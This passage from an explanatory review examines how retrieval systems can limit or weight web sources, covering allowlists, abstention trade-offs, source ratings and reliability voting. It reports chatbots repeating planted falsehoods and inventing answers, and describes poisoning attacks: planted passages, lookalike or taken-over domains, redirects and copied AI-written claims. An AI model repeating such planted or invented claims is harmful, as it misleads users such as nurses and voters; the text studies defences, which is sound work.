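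A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the questions from guidelines published on the two permitted sites, so those sites were known to contain the answers. An operator choosing sites for real users cannot be sure of that. The guidelines also defined the correct answers, so open search might have been marked wrong for an answer based on a European guideline with different advice, even if a European neurologist would have accepted it.

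Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge that this link may have contributed to the gains, but point out that they had reworded some of the material and that no system came close to a perfect score. They also argue that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader literature, so the main cause was probably authoritative sources in general rather than these two sites. This last argument is weak because OpenEvidence's score of 82.5% was barely above the 81.2% that Sonar-Reasoning-Pro achieved on the open web, and OpenEvidence's underlying model is unknown. The researchers propose a better test, which is to keep the American questions and permit only European guideline sites.

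The study does show how well a list can work when somebody has chosen the right sites. With the list, the two stronger versions scored slightly higher than a GPT-4o system that the earlier study had given only the relevant guidelines, so restricting the search was about as good as giving a model the right documents. Between 11% and 22% of the answers still fell short, and a better list would probably not fix many of those. The tests date from March 2025, and newer models may do better on the open web, which would leave less for a list to improve.

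### A list in the instructions

Operators often take the easier route of naming good sources in the prompt. Einarsson and colleagues tested the effect of this in April 2026. The instructions for Evrópuvefur's web-search mode included a long list of trusted domains, such as those of EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices and some news outlets. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro the same 287 questions twice, once with the full instructions and once without the section on choosing sources, which contained the list. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer.

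The list raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), but even with the list, about four in five citations went elsewhere.

Some of the citations outside the list still followed the instructions, which allowed other reputable sources for material that the listed ones did not cover. The list left out much of the Icelandic press, including the news portal Vísir and the public broadcaster RÚV, which together received 157 citations with the list in place. The researchers checked only whether each citation matched the list, so the 21% is not the share of trustworthy citations.

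The result is evidence against relying on an advisory list, but neither run tested an enforced one. The search tool could return any page on the web, and the model chose what to cite. If the software had enforced the list, all citations of web pages would have gone to listed domains. The model might then have been able to answer far fewer of the 287 questions, since most of its citations went to unlisted sites even when it was instructed to favour listed ones.

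Advisory lists also seem unpredictable. Einarsson and colleagues compared the experiment's answers with those the service had produced for the expert review, using the same model, the same questions and nearly the same instructions. The two sets differed in how the model reported its citations and were produced a few days apart. RÚV received 50 citations in each run of the experiment and none in the service's own answers. If such small changes can shift the mix of sources this much, an operator cannot assume that an advisory list will keep working as it did in testing.

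### What a single entry lets in

An allowed domain can contain material of very different quality. The experts who reviewed Evrópuvefur's answers flagged eight citations of Vísir, for example, and every one they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece sent in by a member of the public. Vísir publishes these in a section clearly separate from its news, but an allowlist entry for the whole site admits both. If the news had its own URL path, an operator could allow only that path in Anthropic's search tool, though not in its fetch tool.

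Even a more specific entry would not always be enough, because whether a source is suitable can depend on the claim it is used for, and the list is written before anyone knows the claim. One reviewer flagged a source that an answer used as evidence for a fact, but found the same source very suitable in another answer that described the public debate.

A site can also change hands. If a kidney charity closes and stops paying for its domain, somebody else can register the name and publish anything there. Every allowlist that still contains the domain will admit the new pages. Docker's tool, for instance, matches only the text of the name. Such takeovers are plausible, since some of the scam sites in Podqi's shopping test had revived dead shops. An operator can record who owns each domain when adding it and recheck the ownership from time to time.

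Lookalike addresses are mostly a problem for badly written filters. An imitator can register a trusted name with extra letters in front, and a home-made filter that only compares the end of an address would let it in. Docker's tool treats such an address as an unrelated site. A subtler imitation replaces a letter with one that looks identical in another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in Amazon's name. Anthropic warns that such names can get past domain filters and recommends using only basic Latin characters where possible. A correctly written allowlist should still block the imitation, because its characters differ from those of the real name. The greater danger is that a person copies the false name onto the list, or that an imitation of a blocked site gets past a blocklist.

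Redirects need a separate check because a permitted address can forward the software to a different site. Docker's tool compares every new address with the list and stops before reading anything from a forbidden one. A tool that checked only the first address would give the model text from a forbidden site as if it came from a permitted one. Redirects can also complicate an audit. Einarsson and colleagues had to follow the links their search tool returned to find out which site each citation led to.

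Retracted papers are harder to exclude, because journals usually leave them online with a notice, and an allowlist that includes the journal still admits them. If the software splits documents into passages, it may retrieve a paragraph of results without the notice. Checking each document against a register of retractions could catch these papers, but an allowlist of domains does not check individual documents.

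Masanneck and colleagues propose making the allowlist depend on the question. A separate component would select suitable sources for each question, and the answering model would use only those. For a question about a dose, the component might allow the regulator's site but not a journal's. The researchers have not tested this design, and the component could select unsuitable sources.

### The dose limit with an allowlist

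Suppose the clinic permits only the drug regulator's site. This removes the forum post and the three blogs, along with the 80 mg figure and the repetition that favoured it. The regulator's two pages remain, one giving 20 mg and the other 40 mg. The worst figure the model can now copy is twice the true limit instead of four times. The model still has to use the pages' dates to choose between them.

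Anthropic's search tool would not let the clinic permit the regulator's site and block the outdated page, because it rejects any request that contains both an allowlist and a blocklist. OpenAI's sample code includes both, but the entries are domains, so they could not block a single page. The clinic could instead permit only the section of the site with current documents, if the regulator keeps one, or write its own code to remove the old page after retrieval. The second option requires someone at the clinic to have noticed the old page first.

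Even if the old page were removed, the model could still retrieve an outdated limit in the future. Anthropic's fetch tool stores copies of pages to save time, and the company warns that the text it returns may not be the latest version. If the regulator lowered the limit to 15 mg tomorrow, a stored copy could still show 20 mg, and it would pass the allowlist because it came from an allowed site.

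## What an allowlist leaves out, and who decides what is on it

An allowlist that excludes bad blogs also excludes every good page that nobody thought to include. Some questions then have no permitted source, and whoever maintains the list gains influence over what users can learn. Researchers have measured the loss of coverage at least once, but the maintainer's influence is harder to measure.

### Coverage in the Icelandic comparison

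Einarsson and colleagues put 287 questions to Evrópuvefur's system twice, once with only its curated corpus and once with open web search. The service was not yet public, so a Gemini model wrote the questions from material on esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking site a doctoral student built to follow the referendum debate. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs then judged 449 of the 574 answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so the percentages in the table are shares of the 551 evaluations.

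| Criterion | Curated corpus | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, answered questions only | 89% | 85% |
| Sources relevant, answered questions only | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits, answered questions only | 87% | 72% |

The web's lead in accuracy disappears when unanswered questions are excluded, and the remaining four-point gap is not statistically significant. In corpus mode, the model was instructed to say when the articles did not contain enough information. Of the corpus evaluations that failed the first criterion, 87% were of answers with such a disclaimer. Refusals tend to fail several other criteria too, which lowers the corpus's overall scores.

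The comparison of answered questions is only exploratory, because the system answered different questions in each mode, and those it answered from the corpus may have been mainly the easier ones. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both modes, the system answered 82 only from the web and 8 only from the corpus.

The corpus stops in 2013, while the questions came from the debate of 2026, so this result doesn't show that restricting retrieval loses half the answers. A maintained corpus would cover more, as would an allowlist of live sites, which picks up new pages automatically, but how much more is unknown. Age may not explain all the unanswered questions, since the corpus left 55% of those about historical context unanswered but only 31% of those about the referendum. The corpus was probably incomplete even in 2013, though this comparison is weak evidence because there were only 12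 referendum questions.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and in 6% of the corpus answers (16 of 262). These rates don't show how much safer the corpus is, because reviewers had different flags for the two kinds of source. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag a corpus article only as "outdated", even if it was slanted, because editors had already approved it.

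The 35% is still informative on its own. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. But the average web answer cited almost six sources, so only about one citation in ten drew a flag. In many of their comments, reviewers objected to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. In others, they complained that an answer cited a secondary report when the original was available. Claims from such pages may well be true.

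### When no answer is the better result

Under the reviewers' criteria, a refusal counted as a failure. Einarsson and colleagues argue that a refusal is close to what people should want from a public service, which ought to say when its sources don't cover something. Which view is right depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and abstaining is worth 0. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is more than 0 when

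*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the harm is four times the good, it should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, and if the harm is fifty times the good, 98%.

The same reasoning allows a rough judgement of the Icelandic service. The rates in the table imply that the corpus produced about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers per 100 evaluations, and the web about 78 and 14. Opening the web therefore added some 35 accurate answers and 8 or 9 inaccurate ones, so about 80% of the extra answers were accurate. On these figures, the web was the better choice unless a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right one did good. This threshold is sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If both modes were accurate 87% of the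 time, it would be nearly seven times.

But abstaining is rarely worth exactly 0. A nurse who can't get a dosage figure from the clinic's system may phone a pharmacist and have the right one five minutes later. If abstaining is worth *a*, the condition becomes *p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*). With *a* at 0.8 and *c* at 50, the system should answer only if it is right more than 99.6% of the time. But if the nurse would otherwise ask a chatbot with no restrictions on its sources, *a* could be negative, and refusing would make things worse. A refusal is more useful if it includes other places to ask.

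The rule also suggests that using one policy for all questions is wasteful. An operator could answer from the curated corpus where it has material, search the web for low-stakes questions it doesn't cover, and abstain on the rest. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a modest version of this, letting the web mode draw on Evrópuvefur's own articles. They had kept these off the list of preferred sites for the test, and reviewers noticed several web answers that cited a weaker source when a good Evrópuvefur article existed.

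None of this helps if the model does not abstain. Evrópuvefur's large Gemini model mostly followed its instructions, but the small models that Schuster and colleagues tested hardly ever chose "Can't be answered". Software can't rely on an empty search result either, because a nearest-neighbour search returns the closest articles even if they are far off the subject. The software needs a minimum similarity score, or a separate check that the passages contain an answer.

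Euronews (2025) reported a NewsGuard finding that commercial chatbots no longer declined questions when they lacked information, and that they repeated more falsehoods than in 2024.

### Editorial power

Iceland's foreign ministry funds Evrópuvefur, which is editorially independent, and the government itself proposed the referendum. If the service had enforced an allowlist, whoever maintained the list would have influenced what voters could learn from a public institution just before the vote. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of allowlists for this reason. They say that restricting sources improves reliability but concentrates editorial power and conflicts with open access to information.

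Their own advisory list shows how easily a questionable source can be included. The list came from the classification on esbvaktin.is, and its "reputable news outlets" include the site of the Irish branch of the European Movement, which campaigns for European integration. Elsewhere, one of the reviewers rejected a page as not neutral because the European Movement had published it. Probably nobody intended a slant. Readers can dispute a source they see cited, but they have no way of noticing one that the software never fetched.

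One reply is that open search also selects sources, but nobody is answerable for the selection. When the service searched the web, 57% of its citations of surveyed news outlets were to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and it never cited the public broadcaster. An allowlist at least has an author who can be asked to explain it. This reply has some force, but a search engine's results can favor different sources from one query to the next, while a site left off an allowlist is absent from every answer.

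Publishing the list and its criteria makes mistakes easier to find. Readers can criticize the entry for the European Movement only because Einarsson and colleagues printed their instructions in full. Publication doesn't settle what makes a source trustworthy, which they consider a contested question.

They also propose letting users choose, before they ask, which sites a query may draw on, which would take the decision away from the service. They note that few mainstream systems offer this. But a nurse may not know which sites are reliable on kidney disease, and a committed voter could pick only sites from one side. Choosing between several lists that other people maintain might be more practical. Nobody has tested either arrangement on real users.

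### Wikipedia's list of disputed sources

Since 2018, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a public list of sources whose reliability they repeatedly discuss. It has five grades, from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated" and "blacklisted". According to the list's page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors generally expect at least two significant discussions of a source, or one uninterrupted request for comment (a formal public consultation), before adding it. The page can only summarise those discussions, so an editor with a new argument has to make it in a public forum first.

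Entries can change. The perennial sources list records that editors deprecated the broadcaster 112 Ukraine in 2019 along with a batch of sources linked to Russian disinformation. The following year, somebody pointed out that nobody had discussed it by name. After a new consultation, editors settled on a milder grade, "generally unreliable". Other entries depend on the subject or the date. The technology site CNET counts as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

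Critics doubt that Wikipedia's process is as neutral as it looks. When editors banned most uses of the Daily Mail in 2017, an editorial in The Times suggested that they disliked the Mail's opinions more than its inaccuracy. In 2024 about 120 editors spent two months debating the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, and downgraded it as a source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The foundation that runs Wikipedia replied that it does not intervene in such decisions, so an outside organisation can appeal only to the community that ruled against it. Long-standing verdicts are also hard to change. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide warns that challenging a source on the perennial list is much less likely to succeed than challenging one that editors discussed once.

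The list does have two strengths that few private lists share. Anyone can read the arguments behind a verdict, and a verdict can be limited to particular topics. The League, for example, kept its "generally reliable" grade on extremism in the United States.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list would make a poor allowlist. Its editors say it is neither a set of pre-approved sources nor a set of banned ones, and the search tools' domain filters can't express "CNET, but only before October 2020". Sources are listed because editors have argued about them, so a drug regulator that nobody disputes could well be missing. The list would also be incomplete as a blocklist. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page says there is an endless supply of poor sources that editors have never bothered to discuss.

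### NewsGuard and the fight over its ratings

An operator who doesn't want to judge sources can buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard. Its journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses its owner. A site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose owner NPR could not establish, would presumably lose points for ownership disclosure. The criteria describe a publisher's habits, so a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of a site's claims are true.

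The operator still has to choose a cut-off. In June 2024 NewsGuard gave both Fox News, on the right, and Mother Jones, on the left, a score of 69.5, which it classes as credible with exceptions. A cut-off of 60 would admit both to an allowlist, and a cut-off of 75 would exclude both.

NewsGuard's browser extension, which has worked inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026, only labels the sources the chatbots cite. The labels appear after the model has processed the pages and written its answer, so the extension doesn't reduce the range of sources the model can use. It protects only readers who have installed it and act on its labels.

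American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of favouring left-leaning outlets, citing a 2021 study by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, responded with pairs in which the conservative outlet scored higher, such as Fox News over MSNBC and The Wall Street Journal over The New York Times. Neither argument proves much, because a gap between the average scores of left- and right-leaning outlets could come from biased raters or from real differences in editorial practice, and hand-picked pairs don't show which. It counts somewhat in NewsGuard's favour that researchers have found its ratings agree closely with those of a separate rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, and that in 2019 it reversed its verdict on MailOnline after the site complained.

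The dispute then reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018, and the company handed over more than 40,000 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). That September the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that the new company use no third-party news ratings. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* points out that the first draft of the order did not include this condition. The FTC added it after Newsmax, a conservative channel with a low NewsGuard score, asked for the order to cover NewsGuard.

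NewsGuard, represented by the free-speech group FIRE, sued the FTC in February 2026. The complaint, FIRE's *NewsGuard v. FTC* (2026), argues that government has no business deciding the right balance of private opinion, and calls the merger condition a blacklist. The FTC denied retaliating. It maintained that NewsGuard had not shown that the agency did anything severe enough to deter an ordinary speaker, or that it acted because of anything the company had published.

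Critics have a better argument against a whole industry using the same list than they do about bias. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused the advertising agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis of agreeing on a common standard for which sites to avoid, based partly on NewsGuard's ratings. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* explains the theory that the agencies should have competed to offer better standards, and that because they agreed on one, disfavoured sites lost revenue everywhere at once. The agencies accepted ten-year orders against such agreements, so no trial tested the allegation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling a court that the settlement had made the investigation unnecessary.

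The lawsuit continued over the harm already done. Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer on 6 October about what that harm was. An operator could not learn from a ruling on the FTC's conduct whether the ratings are any good.

The argument about a common list applies to retrieval even if the FTC behaved badly. Broadband Breakfast quotes NewsGuard as saying that its work involves no "blocking of speech at all", which is a fair description of labels, but NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI developers. If many of them filtered out sites with low scores, a site could disappear from many assistants at once, and its readers would never see the label or the reasons for it. Developers could reduce this danger by setting their own thresholds, consulting more than one rater and publishing the result. They would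 also depend less on a single supplier, which matters when a regulator can forbid a company to use one, as happened to Omnicom.

### Keeping a list useful

Lists need continuing work. CNET's decline would have escaped an operator who approved the site in 2019 and never looked again.

Allowlists are harder to compile for small languages. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and there was little good Icelandic material to permit on many of the referendum questions. Lists made for English don't transfer well, because sources and standards differ. For example, the Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while the English one deprecates several Iranian state outlets. Einarsson and colleagues also cite research on "data voids", questions on which authoritative coverage is scarce. In a data void, open search returns whatever somebody has posted, and a search limited to an allowlist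 may return nothing. The list therefore reduces coverage most on the questions where searching without it is most dangerous.

New topics create temporary gaps of the same kind. An operator can record every question the system declines and review the record each week for subjects that need a source. Allowing the websites of primary institutions also helps. Iceland's parliament approved the referendum on 28 May 2026, and its website would probably have covered the decision well before any expert wrote an article for a curated corpus. Official sites are less useful for explaining what a decision means or for finding criticism of the officials.

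Reputable outlets also publish false statements, sometimes for good reasons. An allowlist that included the BBC would admit Thomas Germain's article debunking his own hot-dog hoax, and the software might retrieve only the passage that repeats the false claim. A narrow list also excludes pages that might have exposed a real mistake. If the drug regulator's current page misprinted the tarvexin limit as 200 mg, the only other permitted page would be the outdated one that gives 40 mg.

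## Weighting sources and counting independent confirmation

An allowlist either permits a source or excludes it, and every page from a permitted site counts the same. Software can instead keep more of the retrieved pages and weight some more heavily than others. If the drug regulator misprinted its own figure, for example, pages from other sites could still count against that figure. To do this, the operator needs a reliability estimate for each source and a way to tell whether three pages that agree are three pieces of evidence or one.

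### Multiplying relevance by reliability

The simplest method is reranking, which changes the order of the retrieved pages before the model sees them. The search has already scored each page by its similarity to the question. The software multiplies that score by a reliability prior, a number that somebody assigned to the source in advance:

score = similarity × reliability prior

Only the pages with the highest new scores go to the answering model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They set a prior by hand for each source type, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten questions, the software picked 15 documents by similarity, reranked them and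 kept five.

The average share of relevant documents among those five, called Precision@5, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But "relevant" here means only that a document is on the right topic, so Precision@5 doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers had written ten of the 120 documents to contain false or misleading medical claims, which allowed a more direct test. The share of these documents among the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose on two of the ten questions.

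That result is weak given how favourable the conditions were. Every planted document carried a truthful label as AI-generated or user-generated, which the software could always use to mark it down. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker could avoid the penalty by giving a false document a respectable label. They also ran no significance test on the small set of questions, and they call the results exploratory.

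Many planted documents probably stayed in the results because a collection this small has few good pages on each topic. A user's post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, and a government page needs a similarity above 0.36 to outrank it. If only two or three good pages reach that level, planted documents can take the remaining places, because reranking fills all five unless the operator sets a minimum score.

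The size of the priors matters too. Suppose the forum post about tarvexin uses the nurse's own words and has a similarity of 0.90, while the regulator's drier page has 0.70. If an operator gives the forum a prior of 0.8 and the regulator 1.0, the forum post still ranks first, by 0.72 to 0.70. The regulator's page ranks first only if the forum's prior is less than about 78% (0.70/0.90) of the regulator's. With Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors, it would rank first by 0.63 to 0.36. When they narrowed the gap between their highest and lowest priors to 0.25, Precision@5 on four test questions rose by only 0.05. A gap of 0.65 raised it by 0.30, and widening the gap further brought no more improvement.

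Very strong priors cause the opposite problem, because a reliable page about the wrong drug can outrank a decent page about the right one. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a model with three billion parameters answered about 43% of questions correctly when the software gave relevance and reliability equal weight, but only about 34% when it ranked by reliability alone.

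### How much a source's vote should count

After reranking, the model must still weigh the pages it receives, which small models do badly. For questions with short answers, software can do this too, by getting one answer from each source and adding up the votes, with more weight for better sources.

Probability theory gives the right size for each vote in a simple case. Suppose the tarvexin limit must be either 20 mg or 80 mg, and both are equally likely before anyone reads a page. A source with reliability *p* reports the right figure with probability *p* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. If it reports 20 mg, that report was *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to appear if 20 mg is right as if 80 mg is right. When sources make their errors independently, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source's vote should have the weight

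weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The answer with the larger total weight is more probable. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, because its report is evidence for the other answer.

The table applies this to the regulator's current page, with a reliability of 0.95, and to the three blogs that give 80 mg. It leaves out the regulator's older page and the forum post. All the reliabilities are invented.

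| Assumption about the blogs | Weight for 20 mg | Weight for 80 mg | Probability that 20 mg is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability 0.60, independent | 2.94 | 1.22 | 85% |
| Reliability 0.75, independent | 2.94 | 3.30 | 41% |
| Reliability 0.75, all copied from one | 2.94 | 1.10 | 86% |

Raising the blogs' reliability from 0.60 to 0.75 reverses the answer, although an operator who had checked a handful of their articles could hardly tell which figure was right. Then counting the copies as one source restores the original answer.

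Independence matters even more when there are many possible wrong answers. If a source could report any of ten doses, and the nine wrong ones were equally likely, the weight would become ln(9*p*/(1 − *p*)). Three independent blogs, each with a reliability of only 0.60, would then outweigh the regulator by 7.81 to 5.14, because three people working separately would rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance. But real mistakes are not evenly spread. Blog A's author misread the limit for healthy kidneys, and other writers could easily misread the same line without copying anyone.

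If Blog B always copies Blog A, its report is equally likely whether 80 mg is right or wrong, so it adds a weight of zero. Partial copying can also remove most of the weight. Suppose Blog B copies four times out of five and otherwise does its own research with a reliability of 0.75. Once we know what Blog A reported, Blog B agrees with probability 0.95 if Blog A is right and 0.85 if it is wrong. Its agreement then adds a weight of ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.11, about a tenth of what an independent blog would add.

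### A search update that never happened

Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, asked Perplexity in 2025 for the latest news in her field. According to her article *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), the answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" to Google's search, which did not exist. Perplexity cited posts on two marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-generated. The story spread to other sites, and ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were still repeating it when she wrote the article.

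Ray's "working theory" is that one AI-written article invented the update, and sites that automatically rewrite other sites' articles then copied it from one another. She did not trace who copied whom. Still, separate writers would be very unlikely to invent an update with the same name in the same month, so the posts almost certainly had a common origin. Counting them as independent votes would have raised confidence in the claim with every copy.

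A rule that requires two sources would not have stopped this claim, but it might have stopped another one for a while. In January 2026, Ray published an invented update on her own blog and added that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours, although her site was the only one making it. Ray says that such systems treat repetition as consensus, but in this case a single page was enough. She later deleted the article, partly because other sites had begun to cover it, and by then a two-source rule might have let the claim through.

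Software can look for signs of copying, such as shared wording, links between pages and publication dates. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence, because two sites can both be right without copying. AI rewriting makes copying harder to detect because it changes the wording but keeps the claim. A more robust approach is to identify which organizations could know the fact first-hand, such as Google for a Google update or the regulator for a dose limit. ChatGPT's answer did include a warning that Ray's invented January update did not match Google's formal communications.

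### Estimating reliability from agreement

So far the reliabilities have come from the operator's judgement. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a way of calculating them without anyone checking facts by hand. Their system, RA-RAG, puts the same set of questions to every source separately. The model answers each one using only that source's documents, or replies "I don't know". The software then works in rounds:

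1. It starts by giving every source the same weight.
2. For each question, it takes the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. It scores each source by the share of its answers that match these winners, and turns the scores into new weights.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Their weights are linear, unlike the logarithmic ones above. With *N* sources, a source with an estimated reliability of *w* gets the weight *Nw* − 1, which makes an excellent source easier to outvote. On a question with two possible answers, logarithmic weights let one source with a reliability of 0.99 narrowly beat two with 0.90 (4.60 against 4.39). With the corresponding linear weight, 2*w* − 1, it loses (0.98 against 1.60). An operator who relies on one very good regulator might therefore prefer the logarithmic weights.

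Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with nine simulated sources. Good sources were correct 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, and each had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table shows the share of general-knowledge questions from the Natural Questions dataset that Llama3-8B, a small model, answered correctly. The last column shows what the system could achieve if it were given every source's true reliability.

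| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The method can find two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source picked its falsehood at random from nine wrong answers. On an average question, the seven bad sources give about 3.8 false answers between them, so each wrong answer gets about 0.4 votes, while the true answer gets about 1.5. With so few votes per question, ties and chance agreements are common, and counting every source's vote equally picks the truth only about a third of the time. But over the 200 questions used for the estimate, the two good sources match the winning answers more often than the bad ones do, and the later rounds build on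 that difference.

If the bad sources all told the same falsehood, that falsehood would get almost all of those 3.8 votes and beat the truth. The reliability estimates would also be wrong. Suppose five sources all give the same wrong answer to each question and four always tell the truth. In the first round, the five win every vote, so the software gives them a reliability of 100% and the other four 0%. In the second round, each of the five has a weight of 8 and each of the others a weight of −1. Further rounds don't change the result, and more questions wouldn't help. The method is circular because it measures how often a source agrees with the majority, which is a good guide to the truth only when sources make different errors.

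Hwang and colleagues tested the method on real sources, with encouraging results. They compared claims by two politicians and a breaking-news account on X with the top 20 results from Google News. Fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of the first politician's claims true, and the method estimated 17.5%. It estimated 53.9% for the second politician, against a true figure of 60.6%, and 66.0% for the X account, against 73.8%. However, journalists write a lot about prominent politicians' claims, so the method probably benefited from checks that people had already done. It judged about 95% and 93% of the politicians' individual claims correctly, but only about 80% of the X account's, which were too recent for much corroboration. The researchers expect a similar lack of corroboration to make specialised topics difficult, and a rare drug's dose limit is one example.

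The answering model can also make sources look more independent than they are, because the same model reads all of them and may answer from its own memory. When Llama3-8B received only irrelevant documents, it answered "I don't know" just 51% of the time. It gave the correct answer anyway in 26% of cases and made something up in 23%. Counting such answers would treat the model's memory as confirmation from each source. Hwang and colleagues therefore discard answers that do not match the source's documents, which raised the "I don't know" rate to 91%.

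Asking every source separately takes many model calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and stops when four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Learning from feedback

Feedback from outside the documents can break the circle. In Lu and colleagues' system, a source's score rises when it contributes to a correct answer and falls when it contributes to a wrong one. Users can report whether an answer was correct, or the software can check it against a known answer where one exists. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, stores the scores so that no single administrator can quietly alter them. This partly addresses the worry about concentrated editorial power, at a cost of one to three US cents per update. The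 feedback itself can still be wrong, since a nurse who reads 80 mg and has no reason to doubt it might well report that the answer was correct.

The researchers simulated six sources whose documents ranged from clean to completely corrupted. When every source covered every question, the three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 30.6% to between 42.7% and 49.9%, depending on how the software assigned credit. When each source held different documents, accuracy rose from 28.7% to at most 30.6%, and the source with the best record often didn't have the answer. The second case is closer to the web, where a drug regulator covers drugs and a parliament covers laws.

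In a large collection, people give feedback on only a few documents. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread that feedback by linking documents that support or contradict each other. Each document gets a trust score τ between 0 and 1. For a supporting pair, the software penalizes large values of (τ₁ − τ₂)², which pushes the two scores together. For a contradicting pair, it penalizes large values of (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)², which discourages high scores for both documents. A third term pulls a document's score towards 1 if people have marked it reliable and towards 0 if they have marked it unreliable.

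Agreement alone is not enough, because the first two terms stay the same when every score τ is replaced with 1 − τ. The links can divide the documents into two groups, but only the human feedback can determine which group is right. If a pharmacist marked Blog A as wrong, trust in Blogs B and C would also fall because the three agree, and trust in the regulator's current page would rise.

In Li and Chen's tests, half the questions had planted documents that contradicted the true answer, and feedback covered 30% of all documents. Factual documents made up 77% to 96% of the top five, compared with 38% to 57% when the software ranked by relevance alone. Answers improved by 3 to 11 percentage points over the best competing method. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55%, compared with 38% using ordinary RAG.

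Part of this gain comes from how they built the test. Li and Chen also link documents from the same source as supporting each other. Two of their three datasets had no source information, so they invented source groups and kept factual and false documents in separate ones. This gave the software a strong clue that real websites would rarely provide. Without these groups, the average share of factual documents on the two datasets fell from 92% to 79%, still well above the 62% they got by using the feedback without spreading it. Same-source links would also pass trust from the regulator's current page to its outdated one.

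The feedback is easy to simulate but would take people work to provide. Their collections held about 800 to 1,000 documents, so someone would have to judge at least 240 of them to reach 30%. A smaller effort may be enough, since most of the improvement came from the first 10%, and feedback still helped when 40% of it was wrong. Judging documents this way is feasible for a hospital's own library, but not for the open web.

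### Answering from each passage separately

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) credits the PoisonedRAG attack with first showing that a few planted passages can make a retrieval system give the attacker's chosen answer. Ordinary RAG is vulnerable because it puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where one bad passage can affect how the model treats the rest.

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divides the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a bad passage can spoil only its own group's answer. The software then combines the answers. In one version, it counts how many answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer using only the frequent ones.

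This separation makes it possible to prove a guarantee. In a simplified version with one vote per passage, suppose seven of ten passages support one answer and two support another. An attacker who replaces one passage can move one vote from the leading answer to its rival, making the score 6 to 3. Replacing two makes it 5 to 4, and replacing three reverses the result. The answer is therefore safe against any two bad passages, whatever they contain. In general, the lead must be more than twice the number of passages the attacker can replace.

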